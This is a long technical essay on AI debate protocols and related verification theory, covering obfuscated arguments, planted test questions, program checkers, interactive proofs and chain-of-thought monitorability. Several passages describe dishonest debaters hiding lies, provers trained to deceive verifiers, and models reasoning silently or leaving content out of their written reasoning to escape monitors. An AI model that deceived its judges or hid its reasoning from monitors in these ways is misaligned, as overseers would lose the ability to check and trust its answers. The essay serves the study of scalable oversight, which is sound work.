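Other theorems need far more definitions. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means. When Buzzard wrote his post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. One wrong definition could change the theorem, so the definitions form a conjunctive argument of their own. They are much shorter than the proof, so formalisation leaves experts with an argument they can read in full. Buzzard thinks the best current evidence that the definitions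 are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem with them.

Outside mathematics, the proposal works well when a long calculation rests on a few judgements. Suppose an argument has a million formal steps and 20 that need human judgement, and every step must hold. Once a program has checked the formal steps, the sensitivity is 20, and a person can answer all 20 questions. In the login example, Alice could prove that her program admits only users who meet a written specification. Bob could then argue that the specification overlooks something the owner would call a backdoor.

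Some long arguments fail if any step fails, yet every step depends on judgement, so they fit neither precise mathematics nor noisy evidence. A legal argument, for example, may have to establish thousands of facts, each open to interpretation and necessary to the conclusion. The physics puzzles were somewhat similar. Lean could have checked the algebra in the iceberg argument, but the weak point was whether the debater had considered all the relevant forces.

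## Does a textbook use this theorem? Answers known only through learned judgement

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it is the proof a mathematician would choose. In mid-2025, Jacob Pfau proposed a test of debate based on this difference in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on prover-estimator debate. The debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, but the judge does not. The debaters argue about whether that proof uses theorem Y.

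Every polynomial of degree 1 or more has a root among the complex numbers. Many books prove this using the fact that a function that is bounded and differentiable on the whole complex plane must be constant (Liouville's theorem). If such a polynomial *p* had no root, 1/*p* would be bounded and differentiable on the whole plane, so *p* would be constant, which it isn't. Another proof follows the values of *p* as its input goes round a circle. For a very large circle, the values wind round zero as many times as the degree of *p*. For a tiny circle with the same centre, they don't wind round zero unless *p* has a root at the centre. That number of turns can change only if *p* is zero somewhere on a circle in between, so *p* has a root.

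If the book uses Liouville's theorem, the dishonest debater can present the winding-number proof in full. Every step is correct, so the honest debater has no error to point out, and the two can only argue about taste. The honest debater says that an author who has just proved Liouville's theorem would be unlikely to skip a two-line application of it. The dishonest debater replies that the winding-number proof shows the reader why the root exists.

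Pfau meant such questions as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next, and wanted to find out how often debaters can support a true answer with a stable argument. He thought it unclear what would count as independent evidence here. "It is shorter", "it is clearer" and "most authors would do it this way" may all express the same impression. No results from the test seem to have been published. The most similar test is in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, which includes mathematics problems that only certain theorems can solve and tests whether a monitor can tell which steps a model took. That monitor has a record of the model's work, while Pfau's judge has only what the debaters say.

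The test is attractive because experimenters can check the answer to a question of taste by opening the book. But they would have to choose the books carefully. If 80 of 100 textbooks use Liouville's theorem, a judge can be right 80% of the time by always answering yes, and an honest debater who defends "no" for one of the other 20 has to argue against common practice. The test also differs from research advice, which has many acceptable answers. UK AISI warns in its research agenda on complexity theory that a model could use this freedom to pick a plausible answer that serves some harmful purpose.

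### Two ways of knowing something

Barnes and Christiano hypothesised that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or computation. The other is to generalise from data, as a doctor does who has seen a rash many times. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge. It can check the second kind only if some step-by-step argument supports the same answer. Barnes and Christiano found it plausible that such an argument exists for much of what a model has learned, though it might be very long and very different from how the model reached its answer.

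Taste in proofs can partly be treated this way. In 1949 the mathematician George Pólya asked for "motivated" proofs, in which the reader can see why the author takes each step. A debater could apply this standard by arguing that a certain lemma has no other use in the chapter. But mathematicians seldom publish their reasons for choosing a proof, so a model has to learn most of this taste from patterns across many finished proofs.

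Christiano gives translation as an example of knowledge without a manageable argument. Suppose a model has learned two languages from separate texts without ever seeing a translation between them. It may translate well, but the evidence for what any one word means is scattered across both sets of texts. Barnes counted this among the worst cases for debate, but added in a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that a liar might soon run into contradictions. For example, a debater who claims that the word for "bread" means "stone" would have to explain why people in the texts bake and eat it.

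This is an advantage for the honest side, because it can refute a lie without having an argument for the truth. The honest side has much less of this advantage on the textbook question. A book could use the winding proof, so the false claim contradicts nothing else the judge could look up.

### A second oracle for what the AI has learned

The protocols so far have one oracle, which stands for human judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds another for the debaters' learned heuristics. Call the human oracle *H* and the debaters' oracle *D*. Each takes a question *z* and returns yes (1), no (0) or "don't know", written ⊥. The model assumes that the AI knows everything people know:

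if *D*(*z*) = ⊥, then *H*(*z*) = ⊥

The interesting questions are those that *D* can answer and *H* can't. If the judge has never studied the subject, one such question might be "Would an author who had just proved Liouville's theorem use it here?"

The judge has no access to *D* and no reason to trust a debater's report of it. The formal model therefore also includes an assumed translation, a procedure that reproduces *D*'s answer to any question using only steps that people can judge. Explaining the answer to a question *z* takes at most about *c*(|*z*|) steps, where *c* is a function of the question's length |*z*|. This number can be enormous. In one case the post considers, a full explanation takes as many steps as there are items in the trained model's training data, while that model's own shortcut takes hardly any.

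Debate could settle very efficiently what a neural network's output is. The network does arithmetic, so Alice could write out every multiplication, and a person could check any one of them. If an answer takes 100 billion multiplications, Bob needs only 37 bits to point to a wrong one. But the judge wanted to know whether the book uses Liouville's theorem, and a correct record of the arithmetic shows only that the network's answer is yes. To conclude that the book does use the theorem, the judge also needs some reason to believe that the network is usually right about such things.

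### What "don't know" does to a recursive debate

Suppose Alice's case rests on 1,000 judgements of the kind *D* makes, and that spelling out any one of them takes 10,000 steps a person could follow. The complete argument would have ten million steps. In a recursive debate, she spells out only the judgement that Bob disputes, so she writes 11,000 steps.

This works if *D* knows the answers, because Bob can consult it 1,000 times and pick the judgement that Alice got wrong.

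Now suppose *D* returns ⊥ ("don't know") for all 1,000 judgements. Alice still writes yes or no for each one, and exactly one of her answers is wrong, but she doesn't know which. Consulting *D* doesn't help Bob find it either. If he picks at random, he finds the wrong answer one time in 1,000. To be certain, he has to spell out the judgements one by one, which is the work the recursion was supposed to save. This takes him about five million steps on average and ten million at worst.

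The difference grows with the number of levels. If each answer rests on 1,000 judgements from the level below, a debate through four levels takes about 4,000 steps, while the complete argument takes a trillion. The debate can be this short only if Bob knows which judgement to follow at every level.

Bob could tell the judge that Alice had no way of knowing her answers. The judge can't check this by consulting *D*, and a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint when Alice does know the answers. The judge therefore needs planted questions to test whether Alice has the ability she claims.

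### Three reasons why a true answer can lose

The two-oracle model assumes that every heuristic has a translation. In practice, an honest debater who knows the answer may be in any of three situations, and which guarantee debate loses depends on the situation.

Barnes and Christiano describe a worst case for recursive debate in which a readable argument exists but is so long and unwieldy that the model couldn't find an error in it. Doubly-efficient debate loses completeness in this case because Alice doesn't have time to write the argument out. If the rules let her expand only the disputed parts, the judge has to rule on arguments that nobody can search for errors. The protocol then loses soundness if the judge accepts them and completeness if the judge rejects them.

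The problem is less hopeless when the argument is long but follows the model's own concepts. Either debater would then notice a false part quickly, as with the lemmas behind a primality test, so both completeness and soundness are possible. But the debaters can't convince the judge that they would notice, particularly if their confidence comes from having seen many similar cases. A judge who rejects the argument loses completeness unnecessarily, while one who trusts the debaters loses soundness, because a liar with an obfuscated argument can claim the same confidence. Barnes hopes for a protocol that would detect when debaters can find flaws this way, so that the judge wouldn't have to choose between the two.

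Such a protocol wouldn't help if nobody, including the model, knew a readable argument for the answer. The textbook question may be like this for a debater who recognises the style of a proof at a glance. An honest Alice then has no argument to split into subclaims, so completeness fails. The judge can easily preserve soundness by refusing to reward any answer that comes without an argument. But a developer who wants the model's advice on experiments will be tempted to reward unsupported advice according to how convincing the judge finds it. Soundness then fails too, and the model learns to give the advice that sounds best.

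### Knowing the answer but not its parts

Alice could make up an argument for an answer she has recognised by feel. She might divide "the book uses Liouville's theorem" into subclaims about the order of the chapters, the author's habits and the length of the alternatives. But if she can't judge these subclaims correctly, her decomposition isn't solvable, and the completeness theorems don't apply.

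Suppose that in prover-estimator debate Bob lies about the main answer and hides the lie by giving several true subclaims 70% instead of 100%. If Alice knows the subclaims are true, she says "too low" and gains 0.3 on average, before weighting. If she has no idea whether they are true, she must guess the direction and is as likely to lose 0.3 as to gain it. Knowing the main answer doesn't help her at this stage. Bob's lie has already reduced her opening reward, so he gains overall.

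Alice also does badly under the sampling protocol, where she was already penalised for misjudging a single study. If she judges only 90% of subclaims correctly at each of three levels, she loses about 27% of the runs (1 − 0.9³), far more than a skilful liar would.

### Giving people the model's knowledge in writing

If debate can't check this kind of knowledge case by case, we might instead find grounds for trusting what the model has learned in general. Barnes and Christiano had one such method in mind in 2020, which Christiano called "learning the prior" and Barnes later called imitative generalisation. It has people generalise from the labelled examples, with help from a written guide that the AI has found, whereas ordinary training lets the network generalise in whatever way it happens to.

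For the textbook question, the trainers would collect 1,000 books and look up the answers. The AI then searches for a guide, perhaps a list of remarks on how authors of different schools arrange their material, that maximises

log P(guide) + Σ log P(correct answer to question *i*, given the guide)

The first term measures how plausible people find the guide, and the second measures how well they predict the known answers using it. People then use the best guide to answer questions about books nobody has looked up, and the trainers train a model to imitate them.

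Suppose people without a guide give the right answer a probability of 60% each time, and a good guide raises this to 80%. Over 1,000 questions, the second term rises by 1,000 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 288. The guide is worth having unless people find it so implausible that the first term falls by more than that. A guide that merely listed the 1,000 answers would predict them perfectly and raise the second term by 511. But before looking anything up, people have no reason to expect that list over any other of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones, so the first term would fall by 693, leaving the total lower than with no guide.

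A guide that held everything a large model knows about mathematics would be far too long for anyone to read. People would need AI assistance to judge whether it is plausible and to apply it. If that assistance takes the form of debate, which the method was meant to supplement, obfuscated arguments can return. The guide would also omit anything the AI can't put into words, so the imitating model may be worse than one trained in the ordinary way. Barnes and Christiano expected progress to come from machine learning experiments or theory rather than from more trials with human debaters. The method seems to have remained largely a proposal.

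### Reading the answer from inside the network

Barnes and Christiano's wider aim was for models to report everything they know. For example, a model that recommends a plan because of its predicted consequences should also report those consequences. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, named the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. A natural approach is to train a second program, a reporter, that reads the model's internal state and answers questions about what the model knows. This doesn't require an argument, so it would apply even where no readable argument exists.

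The obstacle is that two very different reporters can get the same score in training. One translates what the network has computed, while the other predicts what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Both give the right answers on questions the trainers can label correctly. They differ on questions people would get wrong, such as whether an attractive research plan will work, and there the trainers have no correct labels to tell them apart. Training on textbooks that people can open would not show which reporter the trainers had got.

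In 2025, Barnes still considered ELK an unmet goal and said that even the hoped-for protocol for trusting long arguments would fall short of it. A related idea is to find "heuristic arguments", which a machine can check but a person may not be able to follow. UK AISI's agenda, published in August 2025, lists them among its open problems. They would be informal arguments about how a mathematical system behaves, such as one that assumes two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection. Researchers would first have to define what makes such an argument good, precisely enough for a program to check it. If they succeed, the judge could accept some answers that have no readable justification, but it would have to trust the definition.

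### Training models to give answers people can check

A developer can also try to reduce how much a model knows only through learned judgement, by rewarding it for answers that a weaker system can verify. In a prover-verifier game, a strong, untrusted prover gives solutions and a weaker, trusted verifier learns to tell right ones from wrong ones. In its agenda, UK AISI recommends earlier work that includes a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI. They used school mathematics problems to train a small verifier against provers that were rewarded either for convincing correct solutions or for convincing incorrect ones. As the models trained, people working under time pressure became better at checking the helpful provers' solutions but worse at spotting errors in the solutions written to deceive.

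Those problems have answer keys and short written solutions, so they provide little evidence about taste. For the textbook question, the same pressure might lead a model to produce a tidy rationale that it did not use to reach its answer. Two questions in the agenda are which problems such games have provable guarantees on and how closely those problems resemble real uses.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards written reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output. The stage needs no correct labels and no monitor. It improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less revealing, in one case because training had compressed it. This makes reasoning a better guide to what the model will do, but not necessarily a good argument. For example, if a model writes "Liouville's theorem feels right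 here", a judge can predict that it will answer "yes" but has no argument to check.

UK AISI's agenda suggests seeking a weaker guarantee. Existing theorems guarantee correct answers, but only on questions that debate can answer correctly. A theorem about honesty would guarantee only that the model gives its best guess. As a first attempt at a definition, the agenda proposes that no small calculation using the model's own heuristics should be much better than chance at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Suppose a model answers correctly for 80% of textbooks. If a short calculation with the same heuristics could pick out most of its mistakes, the model could have known better and wasn't giving its best guess. If no such calculation exists, its errors on the other 20% come from ignorance. This guarantee would be valuable for research advice, but the agenda offers the definition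 as a guess and has no protocol that achieves it.

### Models that reach answers without writing anything down

Recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in these tests that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take those students at most about six minutes.

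*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) finds a similar range with a different method. It estimates how long people need for tasks that the model fails half the time when it answers immediately. The result is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with three minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because many of the tests were too easy for the new model. To compensate, the calculation includes ten imaginary sets of long tasks and assumes the model scores zero on them. Without these sets, the estimate is two and a half hours. Performance also varies by task. Answering immediately, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of the competition mathematics problems but only 15% of the KenKen number puzzles. Appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to a mathematics question raised its accuracy by about 12 percentage points, so it can apparently use meaningless text to do extra computation.

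Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

A competition problem that takes a student 40 minutes usually has a solution of a page or two, and an honest debater can write it out when the debate requires it. Doubly-efficient debate works just as well if Alice first solved the problem silently, because Bob checks the argument she presents, not how she found it. So these models' ability to solve such problems silently doesn't show that they know many things for which no readable argument exists.

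Silent reasoning causes more trouble for protocols in which Bob must know what Alice knows. For the case where Alice plants a bug that Bob can't find, Irving suggested letting Bob see her thoughts or her context. But if she can do the equivalent of half an hour's human work without writing it down, her written thoughts may not include the bug's location. If Bob is a copy of the same model, he can repeat much of her reasoning, but he may not repeat an arbitrary choice she made. 凤凰网 reports that the UK AISI tests also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

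None of these tests measured taste. A variant of Pfau's test could measure it by hiding the book from the debaters as well as the judge. The model would first predict which theorem the author uses, then defend the right answer against a copy of itself. If it named the theorem correctly for 90% of the books but won only 60% of the debates on the same books, the gap would show how much of its judgement it could not defend.

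## Finding a hidden hash input: testing a debater with planted questions

A judge who can't tell whether Alice knows the answers to her subclaims could let Bob test her with a question whose answer he already has. Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed this in June 2024 in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* to expose a debater who answers yes or no when its learned heuristics return only "don't know". They call such a planted question a trapdoor instance, because Bob has a hidden way of knowing the answer.

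In the RSA-2048 debate, Alice divides the number's possible factors into a million intervals and says that none contains a factor. Bob multiplies two large primes of his choice and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, whether a certain interval contains a factor of the product. He picks the interval that contains one of his primes. If the copy says "no", as Alice did for every interval of RSA-2048, Bob can prove it wrong.

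Making the question takes little computation. About one in 355 odd numbers with 1,024 bits is prime, so Bob tests a few hundred numbers to find each prime and then multiplies the two primes. Answering the question without knowing the primes is as hard as factoring RSA-2048.

The planted question becomes part of a recursive debate:

1. Alice writes out her argument, with an answer to every subclaim.
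2. Bob either disputes one of those answers or makes a planted question and puts it to a fresh copy of Alice.
3. If the copy fails to give the right answer, Bob may continue the debate with the planted question in place of Alice's subclaims. If the copy is right, he must dispute one of her own answers.
4. The debate repeats these steps one level down, until a person can judge what remains.

The switch in step 3 helps Bob because he now knows where the error is. If the copy defends its "no" by splitting the interval in two, Bob picks the half that contains his prime, and he can do the same at every later level. If Alice can answer such questions, she loses nothing, since her copy passes the test and Bob has to attack a correct answer.

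This works only if Bob can efficiently make a question and its certificate, even when neither debater could answer the question without the certificate. Alice must also be unable to tell planted questions from those in real debates. If Bob's primes were shorter than those in RSA-2048, for example, the copy could recognise the test by the length of the product. It could then truthfully say it doesn't know, while Alice went on lying about the real number.

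### Hashes with a fixed output

A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input into a string of fixed length. Anyone can compute the output quickly, but nobody knows a much better way to find an input with a given output than trying one input after another. Brown-Cohen and Irving use a hash function *h* that turns 2*n* bits into *n* bits. Half of the input, *x*, is given at random, and the task is to find the other half, *w*, that produces a fixed output, such as a row of zeros:

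given *x*, find *w* such that *h*(*x*, *w*) = 00…0

Problems like this are called proof-of-work problems because a solution shows that someone has done a lot of computing. If *n* is 256, finding a solution takes around 10⁷⁷ attempts, while checking a proposed *w* takes one evaluation of *h*.

To plant such a question, Bob needs an *x* and a *w* that together produce the zeros. He may choose both, but each pair he tries has a one in 2ⁿ chance of working, the same as if someone else had chosen *x*, so he can't expect to find even one. He would also need a new pair for each test, with values of *x* that look random. Alice can therefore make claims about these questions without risking that Bob will catch her this way.

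Now let the output vary as well:

given *x* and *y*, find *w* such that *h*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

In real questions, *x* and *y* are both random. To plant a question, Bob picks *x* and *w* at random, computes *y* = *h*(*x*, *w*), and shows the copy only *x* and *y*. This takes Bob one evaluation of *h*, but finding *w* is as hard for the copy as before.

Every planted question of this type has a solution. But if *h* behaves like a random function, about 37% of real questions have none, because each of the 2ⁿ possible values of *w* has probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ of not hashing to *y*. The copy can't use this difference because it has no feasible way to tell whether a solution exists.

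Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that freedom to choose the output makes planting possible. Other well-known planted problems fit this explanation. To plant a solution in a logical formula, Bob first chooses a true or false value for each variable, then decides which variables to negate so that every clause is true. To plant a group of mutual acquaintances in a random network, he chooses the group and adds any missing links between its members.

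A carelessly planted question can still give away its answer. Suppose every clause has three variables, and Bob picks at random among the seven patterns of negation that make the clause true under his hidden setting. Each variable then appears in the form that agrees with the setting in four of the seven patterns, compared with four of eight if every pattern were allowed. If a variable appears 700 times, about 400 appearances agree with the setting, where chance would give 350, plus or minus about 13. The copy can therefore find the setting by counting which form of each variable appears more often.

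In general, Bob could take any checking procedure *M*, choose *x* and *w*, run *M* on them, and use the output as the target. But the questions must look like those in real debates, and it is unclear how he should choose *x* and *w* to achieve this.

### Shortest and longest paths

One could instead restrict debate to families of questions for which planting always works. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider questions of the form "Given *x* and a check *M*, is there a *w* that passes?" and require that no question be much more common than its opposite, in which *w* must fail the check. If μ is the distribution of real questions and ¬*M* is the opposite check, the condition is

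P_μ(*x*, *M*) < poly(*n*) · P_μ(*x*, ¬*M*)

where poly(*n*) is some polynomial in the size of the question. Bob then draws a question and any candidate *w* he likes. If *w* passes, he asks the question as it stands. If *w* fails, he asks the opposite question, which *w* answers. Either way he has a certificate, and he can make his questions match the real distribution by discarding some of them.

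But the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. Suppose Alice plans routes, and the question is whether a street map has a route of at most 30 blocks from the museum to the station that passes no junction twice. A computer can find the shortest route on a map with a million junctions almost at once. Bob draws a winding route of 44 blocks, which is too long to pass the check. So he asks the opposite question, whether there is a route of *more* than 30 blocks that passes no junction twice, already knowing that there is.

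Deciding whether such long routes exist is NP-hard, so a fast general method would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Trying every route is impractical even on small maps, since a grid of ten by ten blocks has about 1.6 × 10²⁴ routes between opposite corners that pass no junction twice. Complete grids do allow computational shortcuts that irregular maps lack. Nobody has proved that a fast general method is impossible. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) reports that the P versus NP question was still open in November, despite a run of AI results on other famous problems.

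So an honest Alice who can find any shortest route would fail Bob's test. The restriction makes planting easy only if we assume that the debaters also face and can answer questions that no debater with limited computing power should be expected to solve.

### "I don't know"

A reader of the post objected that the copy could answer "I don't know", because even without having seen the debate, it would notice that it doesn't know the factors of Bob's number. Alice might still know the factors of the number under debate, perhaps because she made it herself.

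If the judge counts "I don't know" as a failure, this Alice loses even though all her answers are right, so the debate is no longer complete. If the judge accepts it as an excuse, every liar will use it and pass the test.

Irving, in *All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*, answered that the protocol would need a "coupling argument" to show that the two questions are related in difficulty. Repeated failures on similar questions would then be evidence that Alice can't reliably answer the real one. But Irving and Brown-Cohen didn't know how to state such an assumption in a useful form, so they couldn't make the protocol work. Irving said they had another protocol with better properties. A year later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate, which doesn't use planted questions.

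The missing link matters for everyday questions too. Bob could put a bug into one of the ten blocks of a working program and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether that block is correct. This is easy, but the bugs Bob invents may be simpler than accidental ones. If Alice found all of Bob's bugs but couldn't tell which block of her own giant function is faulty, the test would make her look more trustworthy than she is.

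### A program that can't hide its mistake

Computer scientists had faced a version of this problem decades earlier: how to tell whether to believe a particular answer from a program that gives no proofs. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) introduced program checking, in which a second, simpler program tests the answer by running the first on related inputs.

Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition. Let *P* be the program, *x* the input and *k* the level of confidence the user wants. A checker must do the following:

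- If *P* is correct on every input, the checker says "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If *P*'s answer on *x* is wrong, the checker says "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If *P* is right about *x* but wrong about something else, the checker may give either verdict. The checker is useful only if it takes less time than solving the problem, not counting the time *P* spends answering the checker's questions. Otherwise it could compute the answer itself.

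A standard example is graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and two separate triangles are not isomorphic, although both have six points and six lines.

Suppose the program outputs that graphs *A* and *B* are not isomorphic. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels to make a new graph *H*, and asks the program whether *A* and *H* are isomorphic. A correct program always passes this test by answering "yes" if *H* came from *A* and "no" if it came from *B*.

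But if *A* and *B* are isomorphic, shuffling *A* is exactly as likely to produce any given graph as shuffling *B*. *H* then contains no information about the coin, so the program fails half the time, whatever it answers and however much computing power it has. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million.

If the program instead answers that *A* and *B* are isomorphic, the checker makes it produce the relabelling. The checker attaches a distinctive marker to one point of *A* and to each point of *B* in turn, until the program answers that the marked graphs are isomorphic. It leaves that matching pair marked and moves on to the next point of *A*. Two graphs of 100 points take at most 5,050 questions, and the checker then compares the lines directly. If the program's answers don't lead to a valid relabelling, the program has a bug.

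*H* is a planted question, and here the link that Irving asked for has been proved. A program that wrongly calls two graphs different will fail these tests. Answering "I don't know" doesn't help it either, because a program for comparing graphs should be able to compare any two of them. In a debate, though, there is no guarantee that Alice can answer questions beyond her own subclaims.

### Checking claims about factors and hashes

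Factoring has a checker that needs no planted numbers. Suppose a program answers questions of the form "Does *N* have a factor below *X*?" The checker uses the program's answers for different values of *X* to break *N* into factors. It then confirms by multiplication and a primality test that these are the prime factors of *N*, and checks whether any is below the original *X*.

This would expose the liar in the RSA-2048 debate. If Alice denies that any interval contains a factor, her answers imply that the number is prime, and Fermat's test shows that it isn't. The judge doesn't learn which interval contains the factor, but does learn that Alice can't answer the questions her argument depends on. If Alice made the number herself, she passes, because every question is about that number and she knows its factors. The reader's objection to planted questions therefore doesn't apply.

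With the hash that has a fixed output, the same method works only when Alice says that a suitable *w* exists. The judge can then ask her for *w* one bit at a time, which takes 256 questions when *n* = 256, and check the result with one evaluation of *h*. If she says that none exists, there is no *w* to ask for. The known interactive proofs for such "no" answers require a prover who can count solutions, which complexity theorists believe is much harder than telling whether there are any.

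### Which problems have checkers

Kompella and Adleman built a checker for modular exponentiation, the operation behind both RSA encryption and Fermat's test. It uses the fact that *a*ᵇ × *a*ᶠ = *a*ᵇ⁺ᶠ. Suppose a program wrongly outputs 1 as the remainder when 2⁹⁰ is divided by 91, which would let the composite number 91 pass Fermat's test. The checker picks a random exponent, say 5, and has the program compute the remainders of 2⁵ and 2⁹⁵. The right answers are 32 and 46. If the program returns these, the checker detects an error because 1 × 32 is not 46.

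A program whose errors are consistent with each other could pass this test, so the checker first makes sure that the program is right for most exponents. It starts with exponents small enough that it can do the arithmetic itself and doubles their length at each stage. A 2,048-bit exponent takes only 11 stages, whereas computing the power takes about 2,048 squarings. But an error rate of one in a million requires 220 random tests per stage in just one part of the procedure, so at this size computing the power directly would take less work. The procedure saves work only for much longer exponents.

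Other checkers work for problems far too hard to solve in practice. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) recounts how work on interactive proofs produced checkers for the hardest problems in PSPACE and in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The same work limits checkers to problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have certificates of at most exponential length. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) describes a problem that doesn't seem to have a checker. The problem is to decide whether a logical formula can be true when the formula is too long to write out and is given instead as a small circuit that generates it.

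But for the hard problems in PSPACE, the program has to answer other questions of the same difficulty. A bounded debater can't answer them, so a checker could correctly call it buggy even if it happened to be right about the original question.

Some of these checkers work out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. The permanent of a table of numbers is a sum like the determinant, but without minus signs. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Adding one, two and three times a random table, such as the one with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), gives three new tables with permanents 20, 32 and 46. These values lie on a quadratic curve, so they determine the original permanent, 3 × 20 − 3 × 32 + 46 = 10. In arithmetic modulo a large prime, each new table looks completely random by itself. A program that is right about nearly all random tables can therefore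 be used to find the permanent of any particular table.

No such equations hold for human judgement. An expert's opinions of three altered studies don't determine that expert's opinion of the original, and the theory of debate treats the expert as a black box anyway. A judge could plant a flawed study among real ones to see whether Alice notices, but without a theorem, the judge would have to rely on experience to decide how much her success reveals about the others.

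A second debater may make up for part of this. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* studies a judge who knows that at least one of several oracles is honest, but not which. Picking out the honest one is strictly easier than checking a single program, unless the complexity classes EXP^NP and NEXP, which seem different, are equal. However, the result assumes that the honest oracle answers every question in its class correctly, which a bounded debater again can't guarantee.

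## A computation over a large database: when one AI can prove its answer alone

Debate gives no guarantee if neither debater is honest, so Chen and colleagues studied what an untrusted AI system can prove on its own.

Suppose a regulator has a register of a million companies and asks an AI system whether most of them filed their accounts late. The AI looks up every company and answers yes. The regulator wants to check this answer with far fewer look-ups. In the theory of such proofs, the AI is called the prover and the regulator is called the verifier. The problem is the same if each look-up means asking a person a question.

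### Proof methods that work with a black box

A proof method relativises if it still works when everyone involved can query an oracle, whatever answers the oracle gives. Debate with unlimited computing power relativises. In the formula that represents a whole debate, the judge *H* can query the oracle before deciding who won. The rest of the proof is about which moves win, so it doesn't depend on how *H* decides.

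Without an oracle, a single prover with unlimited computing power can also convince a verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Adi Shamir published this theorem, known as IP (interactive proof) = PSPACE, in 1992. His method turns logic into arithmetic by writing true as 1 and false as 0, so that "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy* and "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*.

A small example shows the main idea. The prover claims that "*x* or *y*" is true for three of the four settings of *x* and *y*. All arithmetic is modulo 97.

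1. The prover sends *x* + 1 as the total of *x* + *y* − *xy* over both values of *y*. The verifier checks that its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 5, for which the total should be 6. The prover sends 5 − 4*y*, whose values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 do add up to 6.
3. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 10, for which 5 − 4*y* is −35. It then calculates *x* + *y* − *xy* for *x* = 5 and *y* = 10, which is also −35.

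If the prover had claimed four settings, it would have had to send a different straight line in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line would almost certainly give a wrong total for the random *x*. The prover would then have to defend that total with another false line, and the verifier would detect the error with its own calculation at the end.

This last calculation fails with an oracle. Suppose the formula is a look-up in a register of four companies, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. The verifier needs the record with first digit 5 and second digit 10, which doesn't exist. A person can't answer a question numbered that way either.

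### When the verifier has to check everything

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no other method can fully solve this problem. Their theorem uses a random oracle, which returns a random answer to each new query and the same answer if the query is repeated. For some computations of *t* steps, the number of queries the verifier makes must grow at least in proportion to *t*.

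Suppose the regulator asks whether the number of late companies is even. Reversing any single record changes the answer. A dishonest prover can pick a company at random, pretend that its record is reversed, and then do what an honest prover would do with the altered register. If the records are random and the verifier looks up 1,000 of the million records, it misses the altered one 99.9% of the time, and everything it sees is then consistent with an honest proof.

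This lie takes hardly any more computation than an honest proof. Barbara and colleagues show that the limit therefore holds even if the prover has limited computing power, and that a longer conversation doesn't help. The lower bound on human answers for long proofs also relies on changing answers that the checker is unlikely to look at. Debate avoids the problem because an honest Bob has made all million look-ups himself and can point to the altered record.

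### Answers that survive some wrong look-ups

The impossibility result does not rule out proofs about computations that don't depend on every look-up. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Suppose 400,000 of the million companies filed late, but the prover claims that most did. Its list of answers must then contain at least 100,001 false entries, just over 10% of the total. If the verifier checks 20 random entries against the register, it misses all the false ones about 12% of the time. With 44 entries, this falls below 1%. In general, if a fraction ε of the entries are false, the verifier needs on the order of 1/ε look-ups to have a good chance of finding one, however large the register is.

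The prover must fix its list before the verifier chooses what to check. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could escape detection by answering every spot check truthfully. If the prover sent the list itself, the verifier would have to read a million entries. When all the look-ups are known from the start, Chen and colleagues avoid this with an interactive proof of proximity, which lets the verifier read only a few places in a long text and still detect any text that is far from every acceptable one.

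### When one look-up depends on another

Now suppose the regulator asks whether most companies have a parent company that filed late. The prover must look up each company's parent and then the parent's accounts. A dishonest prover can name a false parent and report that company's accounts truthfully. A verifier that checks only the accounts finds no error. To catch the lie, it must also check the parent's name, and in a longer chain of lookups it might have to check every entry back to the first.

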